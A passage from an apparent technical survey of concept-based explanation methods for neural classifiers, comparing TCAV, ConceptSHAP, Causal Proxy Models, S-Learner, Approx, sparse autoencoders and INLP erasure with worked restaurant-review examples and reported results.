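2. The framework draws random settings of these concepts. The setting (1, 0, 1) calls for a text with the first and third but not the second.
3. A large pre-trained model rewrites the input to fit each setting.
4. The explained model classifies every rewritten text.
5. A linear regression estimates a weight for each concept from the settings and the outputs.

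With three concepts, the regression in the last step has the form

f(x) ≈ w₀ + w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃

where each b is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight w₁ estimates how much the output rises when the text praises the food, across varying settings of the other two. Because the random settings vary the concepts separately, a correlation in the training data does not by itself produce a high weight, as it would with CONEXP.

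The kind of explanation UnCLE gives depends on the method used for the fitting step. With Anchors, it finds a set of concepts whose presence is enough to keep the prediction the same. With LORE, which fits a decision tree, it also finds changes that would lead to a different prediction. Liu and colleagues applied UnCLE to two text classifiers, three image classifiers and a model that takes both text and images. By their measures, it improved the fidelity of four existing methods by an average of 56.8%.

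The quality of the explanation depends on the rewriting. Liu and colleagues took 250 sentences from each of four datasets, had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each one ten times and used another model to check the results. Between 94.7% and 98.1% of the rewritten sentences met the request, depending on the dataset, but the check covered only the requested concepts. Rewriting a review could remove the praise for the food as instructed but also make the review shorter or angrier, and the regression would attribute the effect of those changes to food.

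The settings also do not fully specify how the concept changes. A text that does not praise the food may criticise it or not mention it, and these can have very different effects on a predicted rating. A user interested in one particular change would have to specify it in the rewriting instructions.

### TCAV: a derivative along a concept direction

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) needs access to the network's internals, first to find a direction for the concept and then to measure how sensitive the output is to that direction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues designed it for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), where a typical question is how much stripes matter for recognising a zebra.

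The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. The user runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of representations h(x). The concept direction v is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary between the groups, pointing towards the striped group.

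For a picture x and a class k, such as "zebra", the sensitivity is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [gₖ(h(x) + εv) − gₖ(h(x))] / ε = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

Here gₖ is the network's score for class k before the scores become probabilities, and ∇gₖ is its gradient with respect to the representation. A positive S(x) means that a small step in the direction of stripes raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of pictures in the class for which S(x) is positive:

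TCAV = (number of class-k inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k inputs)

Any two sets of pictures yield a direction, even if the concept is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

TCAV can give a high score to a concept that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose the invented classifier, whose representation consists of one number for food and one for decor, uses only decor, and the gradient of its "positive" score is (0, 2). If the direction for food is exactly (1, 0), the sensitivity to food is 0. But if most of the examples of good food also have good decor, TCAV's linear classifier may produce the direction (0.8, 0.6). The sensitivity is then 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for every review, and the TCAV score is 1.0, the maximum.

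The same thing may have happened with the coloured bars. Because only the sign of S(x) counts, even a slight tilt towards the correlated concept can produce the maximum score. The significance test would probably not detect the error, since changing the random examples doesn't change the correlation in the concept examples.

The choice of layer also matters, because a TCAV score can fall between 0 and 1 only if a nonlinear step follows the chosen layer. If everything after that layer is a single linear step, the gradient is the same for every input, so all the sensitivities for a class are equal and the score can only be 0 or 1.

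Abraham and colleagues changed TCAV to produce an estimate for each review. They used the value of S(x), limited to between −1 and 1, instead of counting signs. To find the direction for food, they separated reviews that express an opinion of the food from reviews that do not. A step along this direction means roughly "more about the food", whether the opinion is good or bad, so it poorly matches a change from good food to bad.

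Feng and colleagues prove that stored predictions can sometimes replace the gradients. Under their assumptions, the average sensitivity is close to the class-conditioned measure, which requires no derivatives. But the theorem covers only the last layer, and it defines the concept's value as the projection of the representation onto v, so an outsider's concept labels would have to match a quantity inside the network. For an error below 0.1, the model must also assign an input to the class only if its representation lies within about three degrees of the class's direction, a condition few classifiers are likely to meet.

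### ConceptSHAP: dividing the credit

TCAV scores one concept at a time, so it can miss concepts that matter only in combination. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model whose output is the exclusive-or of several independent yes-or-no concepts. With two concepts, the output is "yes" if exactly one is present, so knowing only one of the concepts gives no information about the output.

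ConceptSHAP starts from a completeness score, η, for a set of concepts. The user reduces each representation h(x) to its values along the directions for those concepts. A small trained network then tries to reconstruct the full representation from these values, and the remainder of the explained model, g, makes a prediction from the reconstruction. The score compares the accuracy of these predictions with that of the original model:

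η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 1 means that the concepts preserve everything the model needs for its usual accuracy, and 0 means that predictions from them are no better than guessing. Calculating the score requires access to h(x) and the ability to run g, so queries alone are not enough. Yeh and colleagues use g instead of training a new network to predict the answer directly from the concepts, which keeps the score tied to the model being explained and saves computation.

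Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, then distribute the completeness score. For concept i out of m concepts,

sᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The second bracket is the gain from adding concept i to the set. The first weights the sets so that sᵢ is the average gain over all orders in which one could add the concepts. In the exclusive-or example with two concepts, whichever comes second adds the full score of 1, so each gets 0.5.

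The original method explains the model's accuracy over a whole dataset. Abraham and colleagues adapted it to single predictions by letting η be the class probabilities that g gives for one review after the reconstruction. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 0.4 with no concepts, 0.7 with food alone, 0.3 with service alone and 0.5 with both. Adding food raises the probability by 0.3 if food comes first and by 0.2 if it comes second, so food's score is the average, 0.25. Service's score is the average of −0.1 and −0.2, or −0.15. The two scores add up to 0.1, the total change from 0.4 to 0.5.

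These scores divide up the reconstructed prediction, which may differ from the real one. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on this difference for a broad class of such methods. If a change in the representation never alters the output by more than L times the size of that change, the typical error in the output is at most L times the typical reconstruction error. Checking this also requires access to the model's internals.

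Changing a concept with a high ConceptSHAP score does not necessarily have a large effect. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a classifier of film reviews and tested them by adding typical phrases to the end of every test review, which required only new queries to the classifier. The average score for a positive review was originally 0.516. Phrases from a concept containing direct criticism of the film lowered it to 0.103, while phrases from a milder negative concept lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps detect weakly negative sentences that the other misses.

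### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

Abraham and colleagues call all the methods in their comparison model-agnostic, including those that need weights or retraining. They mean that the explanation is separate from the model, so the same method can explain many different models.

Feng and colleagues use "model-agnostic" for methods that require no knowledge of a model's inner workings, and they explicitly exclude TCAV. Liu and colleagues likewise reserve the term for methods that treat the model as a black box. Being model-agnostic in this sense differs in practice from working with many neural networks. TCAV does the latter, but a user of a proprietary service cannot run it, and nobody can run it on a random forest. For someone choosing a method, the level of access it needs is therefore more informative than the label "model-agnostic".

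### Causal Proxy Models: training an imitation

Wu and colleagues' Causal Proxy Models need access only to the inputs and outputs of the model they explain. A second neural network, the proxy, learns to imitate that model, and users can then freely alter the proxy's internal representations.

Imitating ordinary predictions would not be enough, since two networks can agree on every real review and respond differently when a concept changes. The proxy therefore also trains on pairs consisting of a review x and an approximate counterfactual x̃, which differs from x in one concept. The counterfactual is either a version that a person has edited or another real review with the desired concept values. If q is the proxy and f the explained model, both variants of the method have the goal

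q(x) ≈ f(x)

They differ in how the proxy receives the concept change. The input-token variant adds a special token t to the review, with a separate token for every change, such as "food becomes negative". Its second goal is

q(x; t) ≈ f(x̃)

The proxy takes the original review and the token as input and predicts what the explained model would output for the edited review. In training, this objective has three times the weight of ordinary imitation. To explain a new prediction, the user adds the token and calculates q(x; t) − f(x), without needing a counterfactual text.

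The hidden-state variant sets aside part of the proxy's internal representation for each concept. In the proxy for BERT, each of the four restaurant concepts has 192 numbers in the tenth of twelve layers. During training, the proxy processes the review x, but its numbers for food are replaced with those from a different review s, in which food has the target value. The proxy is again trained to match f(x̃). Since the transplanted numbers are the only indication that the food has changed, the proxy has to learn to store the relevant information about food there. To explain a new prediction, the user transplants the numbers from any training review with the target value and subtracts f(x) from the proxy's output.

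Neither variant takes gradients through the explained model, so the training objectives need only its output probabilities. When real reviews serve as counterfactuals, stored outputs are enough. Wu and colleagues formed 74,574 counterfactual pairs this way from a training set of 1,755 original reviews. Human-edited counterfactuals are new texts, so the explained model has to be run on them.

The published experiments, however, used more than the model's outputs. Wu and colleagues gave each proxy the same architecture and starting weights as the model it was meant to explain, so it imitated the model's ordinary behaviour perfectly from the start. Someone without those weights would have to start from something else, perhaps a similar public model, and would probably get a worse imitation. A baseline with random weights performed very badly, but its near-useless predictions suggest that it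 had not been trained to imitate the model. It is therefore still uncertain how well a proxy works when its builder has only the model's outputs.

The proxy's errors in imitating the model can also look like concept effects. Suppose food has no effect, so the explained model gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 before and after the change, but the proxy predicts 0.55 for the changed review. The method will report an effect of 0.05. Every explained model also needs its own proxy. Wu and colleagues trained separate ones for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network. If a provider updates its online model, an outsider's proxy will still describe the old version until someone retrains it.

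A developer can also deploy the proxy in place of the original model. The hidden-state proxy for BERT, trained on human-edited reviews, scored 0.69 on a measure of accuracy that weights the five star ratings equally, against 0.70 for the original. Wu and colleagues found that the proxies predicted their own responses to concept changes at least as well as they predicted the original models' responses, and usually better. Deploying the proxy would therefore give future users a model that is easier to explain. It would not help someone the original model had already rejected, because an explanation of that decision has to describe the model that made it.

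## Which concept labels a method needs, and when

A Causal Proxy Model can explain a prediction for a new, unlabelled review, but its training pairs depend on concept labels or on people who edit reviews. Whether a method needs labels therefore depends on the stage, such as training or explaining a new prediction.

### Building, requesting and scoring

A method may need concept labels when someone builds the explainer, when a user requests an explanation of a prediction, and when a researcher scores that explanation against the true concept effect. A request can require up to three things: the concept's current value c, its target value c′, and the values of all the other concepts in the input. The user chooses the target value, but a person or a classifier has to supply the rest.

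| Method | To build the explainer | To request an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CONEXP | The concept's value in every stored input | c and c′ |
| S-Learner | All concept values in every stored input | All concept values in the input, and c′ |
| Approx | All concept values in a pool of real inputs | The other concepts' values in the input, and c′ |
| TCAV, ConceptSHAP | Examples with and without each concept | Nothing |
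| INLP, CausaLM | Labelled examples of the concept; CausaLM can also use labels for a correlated concept | Nothing, because the target is always "unknown" |
| Causal Proxy Models | Pairs that differ in one concept | c′ |
| LLM-generated counterfactuals | Nothing | c′ |

Some explainers can be built with concept labels for only part of the dataset. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) analysed classifiers of simple shapes using 100 labelled images, and a classifier of 200 bird species using 15 labelled photographs per species. Their method learns to predict the remaining labels from the classifier's hidden layers, using whichever layer works best for each concept, so it needs access to those layers. The bird classifier still required 336,000 labels, because each of the 3,000 photographs had 112 yes-or-no labels.

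Researchers can also use an LLM while building an explanation method. Gat and colleagues used one to write counterfactuals for training a network that finds similar reviews. Once trained, the network could match a new review to an existing one up to 1,000 times faster than the LLM could write a counterfactual.

Scoring explanations requires the most reliable labels, because a labelling error can make a good explanation look bad. For their benchmark, Abraham and colleagues had five people label each concept in each review and used the value that at least three chose. In 99% of the edited reviews, this majority label matched the editor's intended change. Some unedited reviews were harder to label, such as "The food was average, but the service was terrible", for which three people labelled the food negative, one positive and one unknown.

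Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by generating each text from concept values set by their causal model. The values are certain, but the text may not express them. Human readers could find or infer 94.2% of the intended values on average, but only 84.7% in the CV dataset, possibly because the LLM that wrote the texts filters socially sensitive content. In image research, *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a vision-language model that seemed unable to express a concept until the researchers found that the concept labels were wrong.

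### Approx: a real review in place of a counterfactual

Approx estimates a concept effect by subtracting two outputs of the explained model:

Approx(x, c′) = f(x′) − f(x)

Here x is the review to be explained, and x′ is another real review that has the target value for the concept and matches x on all the other concepts. The lobster review praises the food and the decor, criticises the service and does not mention noise. To estimate the effect of bad food, one looks for a real review with bad food, good ambiance, bad service and no mention of noise.

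Such a review becomes harder to find as the number of concepts grows. Four concepts with three values each have 81 combinations. The disease dataset of Toker and colleagues has seven symptoms with three levels each, or 2,187 combinations, but only about 500 texts for building explainers. Symptoms tend to occur in patterns, so exact matches are more common than if every combination were equally likely, but the researchers still had to allow one mismatch when no exact match existed.

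ConVecs, a variant of Approx, compares the label classifier's probabilities for every concept value, whereas Approx uses only the most probable values. This retains information about how uncertain each label is. ConVecs reduced the average distance between the estimated and true effects from 0.48 to 0.44 on the disease dataset, but only from 0.45 to 0.44 across all three datasets.

### S-Learner: a regression on the labels

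S-Learner does not need a matching review. To build it, one fits a logistic regression, E, that predicts the explained model's output from the concept values alone. For a new review, one runs the regression twice, changing only the value of the concept in question:

S-Learner(x, c, c′) = E(concept values of x with C = c′) − E(concept values of x with C = c)

S-Learner's regression takes only the concept labels as input, so two reviews with the same concept values get the same explanation, even if one devotes a paragraph to the food and the other a single word. However, S-Learner can estimate the effect of a combination of concept values that never occurs in the data, provided that the pattern learned from other combinations still holds.

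### How a labelling error reaches the explanation

Abraham and colleagues ran both methods on predicted labels, since a user with a new review would rarely have human labels. An error in a predicted label affects the two methods differently.

Suppose the classifier wrongly labels the service in the lobster review as good. Approx will then search for a review with bad food and good service. BERT's average effects for these two changes are −1.90 stars for food and +1.42 for service. If these effects add up, Approx will report a fall of 0.48 stars, about a quarter of the correct amount, and attribute all of it to food.

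A wrong food label on the original review would do no harm here, because Approx uses the model's actual output for that review. But a wrong label on the matching review would distort the estimate, because if that review actually describes good food, Approx compares two reviews with good food and finds almost no effect.

In an invented example of S-Learner, a regression gives the log-odds of a "positive" prediction as 0.5 + 2F + S, where F is food and S is service. Each is 1 if good, 0 if unmentioned and −1 if bad. A review has good food and bad service, and the user asks how the prediction would change if the food were bad.

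| Predicted labels | Probability now | Probability with bad food | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.82 | 0.08 | −0.74 |
| Service wrongly labelled good | 0.97 | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| Food wrongly labelled unmentioned | 0.38 | 0.08 | −0.30 |

An error in the service label changes the estimated effect of food only because the logistic curve flattens near 0 and 1. An error in the food label is worse, because S-Learner then estimates the effect of a different change.

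These errors are probably common. On the test reviews, the label classifiers scored between 0.82 and 0.90 on macro-F1, which averages performance on the three values. If each label were right 88% of the time and the errors were independent, all four labels would be right for roughly 60% of reviews. Approx depends on three labels of the original review and four of its match, and all seven would be right roughly 41% of the time. Many errors will matter less than the one in the lobster example, since some concepts, such as noise, have a much smaller effect than service.

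### When a concept has no labels at all

Labels may also be missing for a whole concept. *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) shows that this can bias the estimated effects of the concepts that do have labels. For example, if nobody has labelled ambiance, and good food tends to come with good ambiance, a regression's estimate of food's effect will include part of ambiance's effect.

They tested this by hiding concepts in the restaurant reviews. For BERT, S-Learner's average error was 1.10 with one concept hidden and 1.29 with two. Their own method adds "pseudo-concepts" to the regression. These are quantities calculated from a network's internal representation of the review, after removing everything the labelled concepts can predict linearly. The method's average error was 0.99 with one concept hidden and 1.02 with two.

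The pseudo-concepts may not reduce the bias, although Gao and Chen conclude that they do. In a least-squares regression, adding variables orthogonal to the existing ones leaves the existing weights unchanged. The pseudo-concepts are orthogonal to the labelled concepts by design, so the weight on food would still include part of ambiance's effect.

A better fit to individual reviews is a more likely explanation. Gao and Chen's formulas for both methods estimate the effect as the regression's prediction for the changed concept values minus the explained model's actual output. Any error in the regression's fit therefore becomes part of the estimated effect, and the pseudo-concepts reduce that error. In the version of S-Learner that Abraham and colleagues used, both terms come from the regression, so this error largely cancels out.

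### A review that does not mention the food

Suppose a review says nothing about the food, and a user wants to know how BERT's predicted rating would change if it did. The answer depends on what the review would say. Abraham and colleagues measured the average effects of changing a concept from positive or negative to unknown, and reversing the signs gives the effects of adding an opinion:

| Unmentioned concept | Change to positive (stars) | Change to negative (stars) | Least possible worst-case error of a single answer |
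|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +0.82 | −1.00 | 0.91 |
| Service | +0.45 | −0.89 | 0.67 |
| Ambiance | +0.50 | −0.79 | 0.65 |
| Noise | +0.23 | −0.44 | 0.34 |

Because TCAV gives one answer for both changes, it can do no better than the last column shows. For food, the midpoint between the two effects is −0.09, which is 0.91 stars from each, and any other answer would be further from one of them. A better concept direction or more access to the network would not remove this error, because TCAV lacks the information that distinguishes the two changes.

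Adding only the sign of the change would remove most of the error. A method that returned +0.91 for praise and −0.91 for criticism would be off by 0.09 stars in each case. The user already knows the sign, so nobody would need to label the review.

The single answer is a fault only for some questions. Besides the individual and average concept effects, Abraham and colleagues define the average size of a concept's effects regardless of direction, which a single number can express. For food, the three possible changes between positive, negative and unknown have average effects of 1.90, 1.00 and 0.82 stars, so their mean size is 1.24 stars. For noise, it is 0.47 stars. Someone who wants to know which concepts affect BERT's predictions most can use these numbers without specifying a change.

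INLP estimates only the effect of removing a concept. If a review doesn't mention the food, that effect is zero, so INLP can't show how the model's output would change if the review praised or criticized the food.

Some concepts have no suitable "unknown" value. Toker and colleagues used a concept-erasure method only on their disease dataset, because a symptom can be absent, whereas the changes they studied in concepts such as gender replaced one definite value with another.

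Abraham and colleagues reasonably score every method on specific changes, because they consider explaining an actual prediction the most practical goal. A method that scores poorly on this test may still rank concepts well by importance, but its undirected scores should not be presented as answers to questions about specific changes.

### Discovering concepts and then naming them

Unsupervised methods can find directions in a network's internal representation without concept labels, but a user interested in a specific concept, such as food, still has to find out which direction, if any, represents it.

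Poché and colleagues compared two ways of interpreting such directions in text classifiers. The first lists the five words that activate a direction most and, if the direction can take negative values, the five that activate it least. The reader then has to name the concept. In the second, an LLM proposes concept names and writes sentences to represent each one. Each direction gets the name whose sentences activate it most.

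This automatic naming is a form of labelling, because the LLM's sentences serve as labelled examples. Its accuracy also depends on the list of candidates, because some name always ranks first, even if none of them fits. If the list included "food" but not "price", a direction for price might get the name "food" because reviews often discuss the two together.

A method that discovers its own concepts may still need more labels after naming them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a method that uses discovery to choose which concepts to label. It names the concepts, then collects labels for up to 1,000 images per concept. Each image is marked as having the concept, lacking it or not annotated, and a new layer learns to predict the named concepts from these labels.

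Poché and colleagues score explanations without concept labels. They give an LLM the explanations and examples of the classifier's predictions, then test how well it predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts. A wrong concept name lowers the score only if it leads to wrong predictions, so a high score does not guarantee that every name is right.

### Labels from language and vision-language models

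Large pre-trained models can now supply concept labels at a scale that would be too expensive with human annotators. Most of the recent evidence on how reliable these labels are comes from image classifiers with a concept bottleneck.

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show that when a new concept layer is trained on a frozen network using labels with errors, the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number. Errors that are unrelated to the network's internal activations can cancel out in training. But if a labelling model labels every image of water as containing a boat, the concept layer will learn to detect water.

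They tested this on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, for which the true labels are known. The table shows how often the resulting concept layer predicted the concepts correctly and how accurately the whole model classified the images. The last column gives the results when the trained final classifier is replaced with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts.

| Source of training labels | Concept accuracy | Classification accuracy | Accuracy with the correct rule |
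|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Classification accuracy is almost no evidence of concept quality, because the trained final classifier can use whatever information the concept layer contains, even if the names are wrong. Concept accuracy can also mislead, as Grounding DINO's result shows. It often failed to detect concepts that were present. Such misses may lower concept accuracy only slightly when most concepts are absent from any one image, but they make it nearly impossible to derive the right class. These models learned from natural images, so they may do better on photographs than on shapes against a white background.

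The reassuring result for random errors does not hold for every explainer. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 for reviews with good food and 0.4 for those with bad food, with no confounding and equal numbers of each. With accurate labels, CONEXP reports the correct difference of 0.4. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the averages become 0.7 and 0.5, and the difference falls to 0.2. More data would not correct this. Random errors at request time do not cancel out either, because the user asks about a single review.

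Missing labels can also be mistaken for negative ones. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), an object detector checks each training image only for concepts associated with its class, and the original training procedure treats all other concepts as absent. An image of a kitchen might then be labelled as having no window because the detector never checked for one. The recommended alternative leaves unchecked concepts out of the training objective. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the two procedures differed by only 0.47 percentage points in classification accuracy, but accuracy is weak evidence of whether the concepts are right. Similarly, in reviews, "unknown" should mean that someone has checked and found no mention of the food.

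Another approach is to accept only the labels that seem trustworthy. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of concepts that an LLM has assigned to images and uses a separate calibration set to choose a threshold for accepting them. Its statistical guarantee covers how specific the accepted concepts are to the image's class, how well they cover the candidates and how little they overlap. A concept can do well on all three and still be absent from the image. For example, "yellow beak" may be typical of a species but wrong for a photograph in which a branch hides the bird's head.

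## Where a concept is represented, and how it is removed

Even with reliable labels for food, an explainer that works inside the network has to find what corresponds to food in the internal representation h(x). This could be a single number, a direction or a block of numbers. An explainer's assumption about this form limits which concepts it can detect and how it can alter them.

### The forms a concept can take

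Kůr and colleagues describe these forms in a common notation. The network is f = g∘h as before, and z = h(x) is the internal representation of an input. A concept extractor e works in two steps:

e(z) = σ(π(z))

The probe π extracts the concept's representation from z, and the activation function σ turns that representation into a score from 0 to 1 for the concept's presence. "Probe" now means any function that does this extraction, not only a trained classifier. In TCAV, π(z) = w·z + β, where w holds the classifier's weights and β is a constant, and σ returns 1 if π(z) is positive and 0 otherwise. Other probes return many numbers, which can record both whether a concept is present and how it appears.

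| Form | Example | What the probe returns | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron or channel | Network dissection | The activation of one unit | One unit responds to the concept and to little else |
| Direction | TCAV | w·z + β | The concept gets stronger along a straight line |
| Region | CAR (concept activation regions) | A position relative to a curved boundary | Examples of the concept lie close together |
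| Subspace | MCD (multi-dimensional concept discovery) | The part of z that lies along several directions | The concept needs several directions, and they form a flat space |
| Vector embedding | Concept embedding model | A block of numbers | Training has put the concept's information in its own block |
| Spatial map | ICE (invertible concept-based explanations) | One number for each image location | A direction means the same thing at every location |
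| Dictionary entry | CRAFT, sparse autoencoders | The weight of one entry in a sum | z is a sum of reusable parts |
| Bottleneck unit | Concept bottleneck model | One concept score | The listed concepts contain everything the task needs |

The assumption that each neuron represents one concept often fails. Lee and colleagues describe work in which a combination of filters represented a concept better than any one filter did. In other work, a filter matched a logical formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" better than it matched one concept. A common explanation, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give in *Steering LLMs?*, is that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so each neuron has to respond to several.

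Directions can't represent every concept either. Suppose one number in z records how hot the soup was, from cold to scalding. The concept "served at the right temperature" lies in the middle of this range, but the score along a direction is always highest at one end. CAR can represent the concept as a region in the middle because its classifier can have curved boundaries. With a region, though, no single change to z always strengthens the concept, since the number has to go up for cold soup and down for scalding soup.

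ICE and CRAFT build their dictionaries by non-negative matrix factorisation. ICE collects the representations of all image locations in a table Z and looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to Z. One table holds the concept directions, and the other holds the amount of each concept at each location. Because no entry is negative, concepts can only add to one another. To calculate a concept's contribution to the class score, ICE multiplies the concept's average amount across the image by a weight for the class.

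### Bottleneck units and embeddings

In a concept bottleneck model, h(x) is the list of concept scores, so a developer can see whether a mistake came from a wrong score or from the way g used correct ones.

The design assumes that once the concept values are known, the input contains no further information about the answer. Knab and colleagues point out that an incomplete list of concepts leads either to lower accuracy or to leakage, in which the scores for other concepts start to carry information about the missing one. This happens, for example, when price affects a review's rating and the model has no unit for price.

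Some bottleneck models give g the raw scores, before a sigmoid function maps them to values between 0 and 1. A raw score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a raw score of 5 becomes 0.99, so a user would read both as "present", but with a linear g, the raw score of 5 contributes 2.5 times as much to the output. Kůr and colleagues therefore classify these versions as concept embedding models, in which g receives more than the scores the user sees.

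The standard concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept, v⁺ for its presence and v⁻ for its absence, along with a probability p that the concept is present. It then passes g the mixture

p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻

The vectors can hold details that a single score would lose, which can improve accuracy. But two bird photographs with the same score p for "hooked beak" may have different vectors passed to g, so the score no longer fully describes the concept's influence on the prediction.

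Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, represent each concept with one vector. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode how it is present. One of their test cases is a controller that keeps one aircraft in formation behind another. The length of the "climb" vector indicates whether the aircraft is climbing, and its direction might encode how steeply.

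### What a good reconstruction guarantees

Methods that discover concepts usually include a decoder D, which rebuilds the representation from the concepts. The probes together form an encoder E, and the pair (E, D) is a concept autoencoder. Running g on the rebuilt representation gives a substitute for the explained model:

f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x))))

Kůr and colleagues define three errors, each a root mean square over inputs:

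- The reconstruction error, RE, is the difference between h(x) and the rebuilt representation.
- The fidelity error, FE, is the difference between f(x) and f_A(x).
- The model completeness error, MCE, is the smallest possible difference between f(x) and any function of the concept representations.

Let L again be the most by which g can magnify a difference between two representations, known as its Lipschitz constant. Then

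MCE ≤ FE ≤ L × RE

The first inequality holds because g∘D is one of the functions MCE allows. The second is the limit already described for ConceptSHAP's reconstructed predictions.

The invented classifier with one number for food and one for decor shows how loose this bound can be. Let each number be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the "positive" score be twice the decor number, so L = 2. One autoencoder keeps decor and sets food to 0, and another keeps food and sets decor to 0. Both have a reconstruction error of 1, so the bound is 2 for both. The first has a fidelity error of 0 because it reproduces every output exactly, while the second has a fidelity error of 2. A large reconstruction error therefore does not show that fidelity is bad, although the bound guarantees good fidelity when the reconstruction error is small.

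Kůr and colleagues measured this slack in ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five ways of building autoencoders. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was 25–27% of the bound. One stage earlier, it was 9–11%. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that g hardly amplifies, and at the earlier stage, errors at different image locations also partly cancelled. Training a new final step on the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so g∘D was already close to the best function they could find.

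The decoder can also be used to divide a prediction among the concepts. One can measure a concept's contribution by adding it to an empty representation, removing it from the full one, or multiplying its value by the gradient. If g∘D is a weighted sum plus a constant, the three rules agree, and the contributions and the constant add up exactly to f_A(x), though not necessarily to f(x). With a nonlinear decoder, the guaranteed limit on the total error was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so the limit is of little practical use.

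None of these results guarantees that the concepts match their names, as Kůr and colleagues acknowledge. Swapping the names "food" and "decor" would leave all three errors unchanged. The encoder could also return food + decor and food − decor. A decoder can recover food and decor from these, so all three errors would be zero although neither output is food or decor. Someone might still name the first output "food" because it is high in reviews that praise the food. The bounds also don't apply to TCAV, which has no decoder.

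### Sparse autoencoders and supervised directions

A sparse autoencoder is a concept autoencoder with a very large dictionary. Its encoder gives each entry a score and sets low scores to zero, and its decoder adds up the entries' directions, weighted by their scores. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active entries. Jørgensen and Hansen's main test used dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, with about ten entries active at a time. The entries, often called features, have no names because training uses no concept labels.

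*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these features with directions learned from labelled examples. It used 500 concepts from a public list of feature names, with 144 training texts for each concept, half of which contained it. The simplest supervised method, difference in means, subtracts the average representation of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it.

The benchmark tests detection and steering. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the researchers add a direction to the representation while the model generates text, and an LLM grades the result from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

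| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its published name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

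Much of the sparse autoencoders' weakness in detecting concepts came from choosing features by name. The dictionary often contained a feature that detected the concept well, but its name did not match the concept. Wu and colleagues note that the automatically generated names tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Word counts did almost as well as the best methods, so detecting the tested concepts did not require much understanding of the text.

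The linear probe was among the best at detection but poor at steering. One possible reason is that a classifier's weights also compensate for irrelevant variation. Suppose a representation contains two numbers, food + length and length, where length is that of the review. A classifier can recover food exactly with the weights (1, −1). But a change in food alone moves the representation along (1, 0), and a step along (1, −1) would also reduce the review length passed to later layers. If food and length are uncorrelated, difference in means finds (1, 0).

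Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut the conclusion about sparse autoencoders. They named features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic. For each feature, they measured how much of each post activated it and found the tag that best matched this pattern, then kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that scored 0.615 in the original comparison, but less well than prompting. Random features with their published names performed about as badly as before, which suggests that the improvement came from better selection and naming.

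The rebuttal covers only the tags that features matched best, and the dictionary may have no good feature for a concept chosen in advance, such as gender. If labelled examples are available, learning a direction from them is more direct. Both studies steered a model's writing, so neither tested how well features or directions estimate a concept's effect on a classifier.

### INLP: repeated projection

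Erasure methods delete a concept from the representation and run the rest of the network, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. If r is the eraser, the estimated effect is

g(r(h(x))) − g(h(x))

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP, or iterative nullspace projection. For a concept with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from z, and let w be its weights, scaled to length 1.
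2. Replace z with z − (w·z)w, which removes the part of z that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

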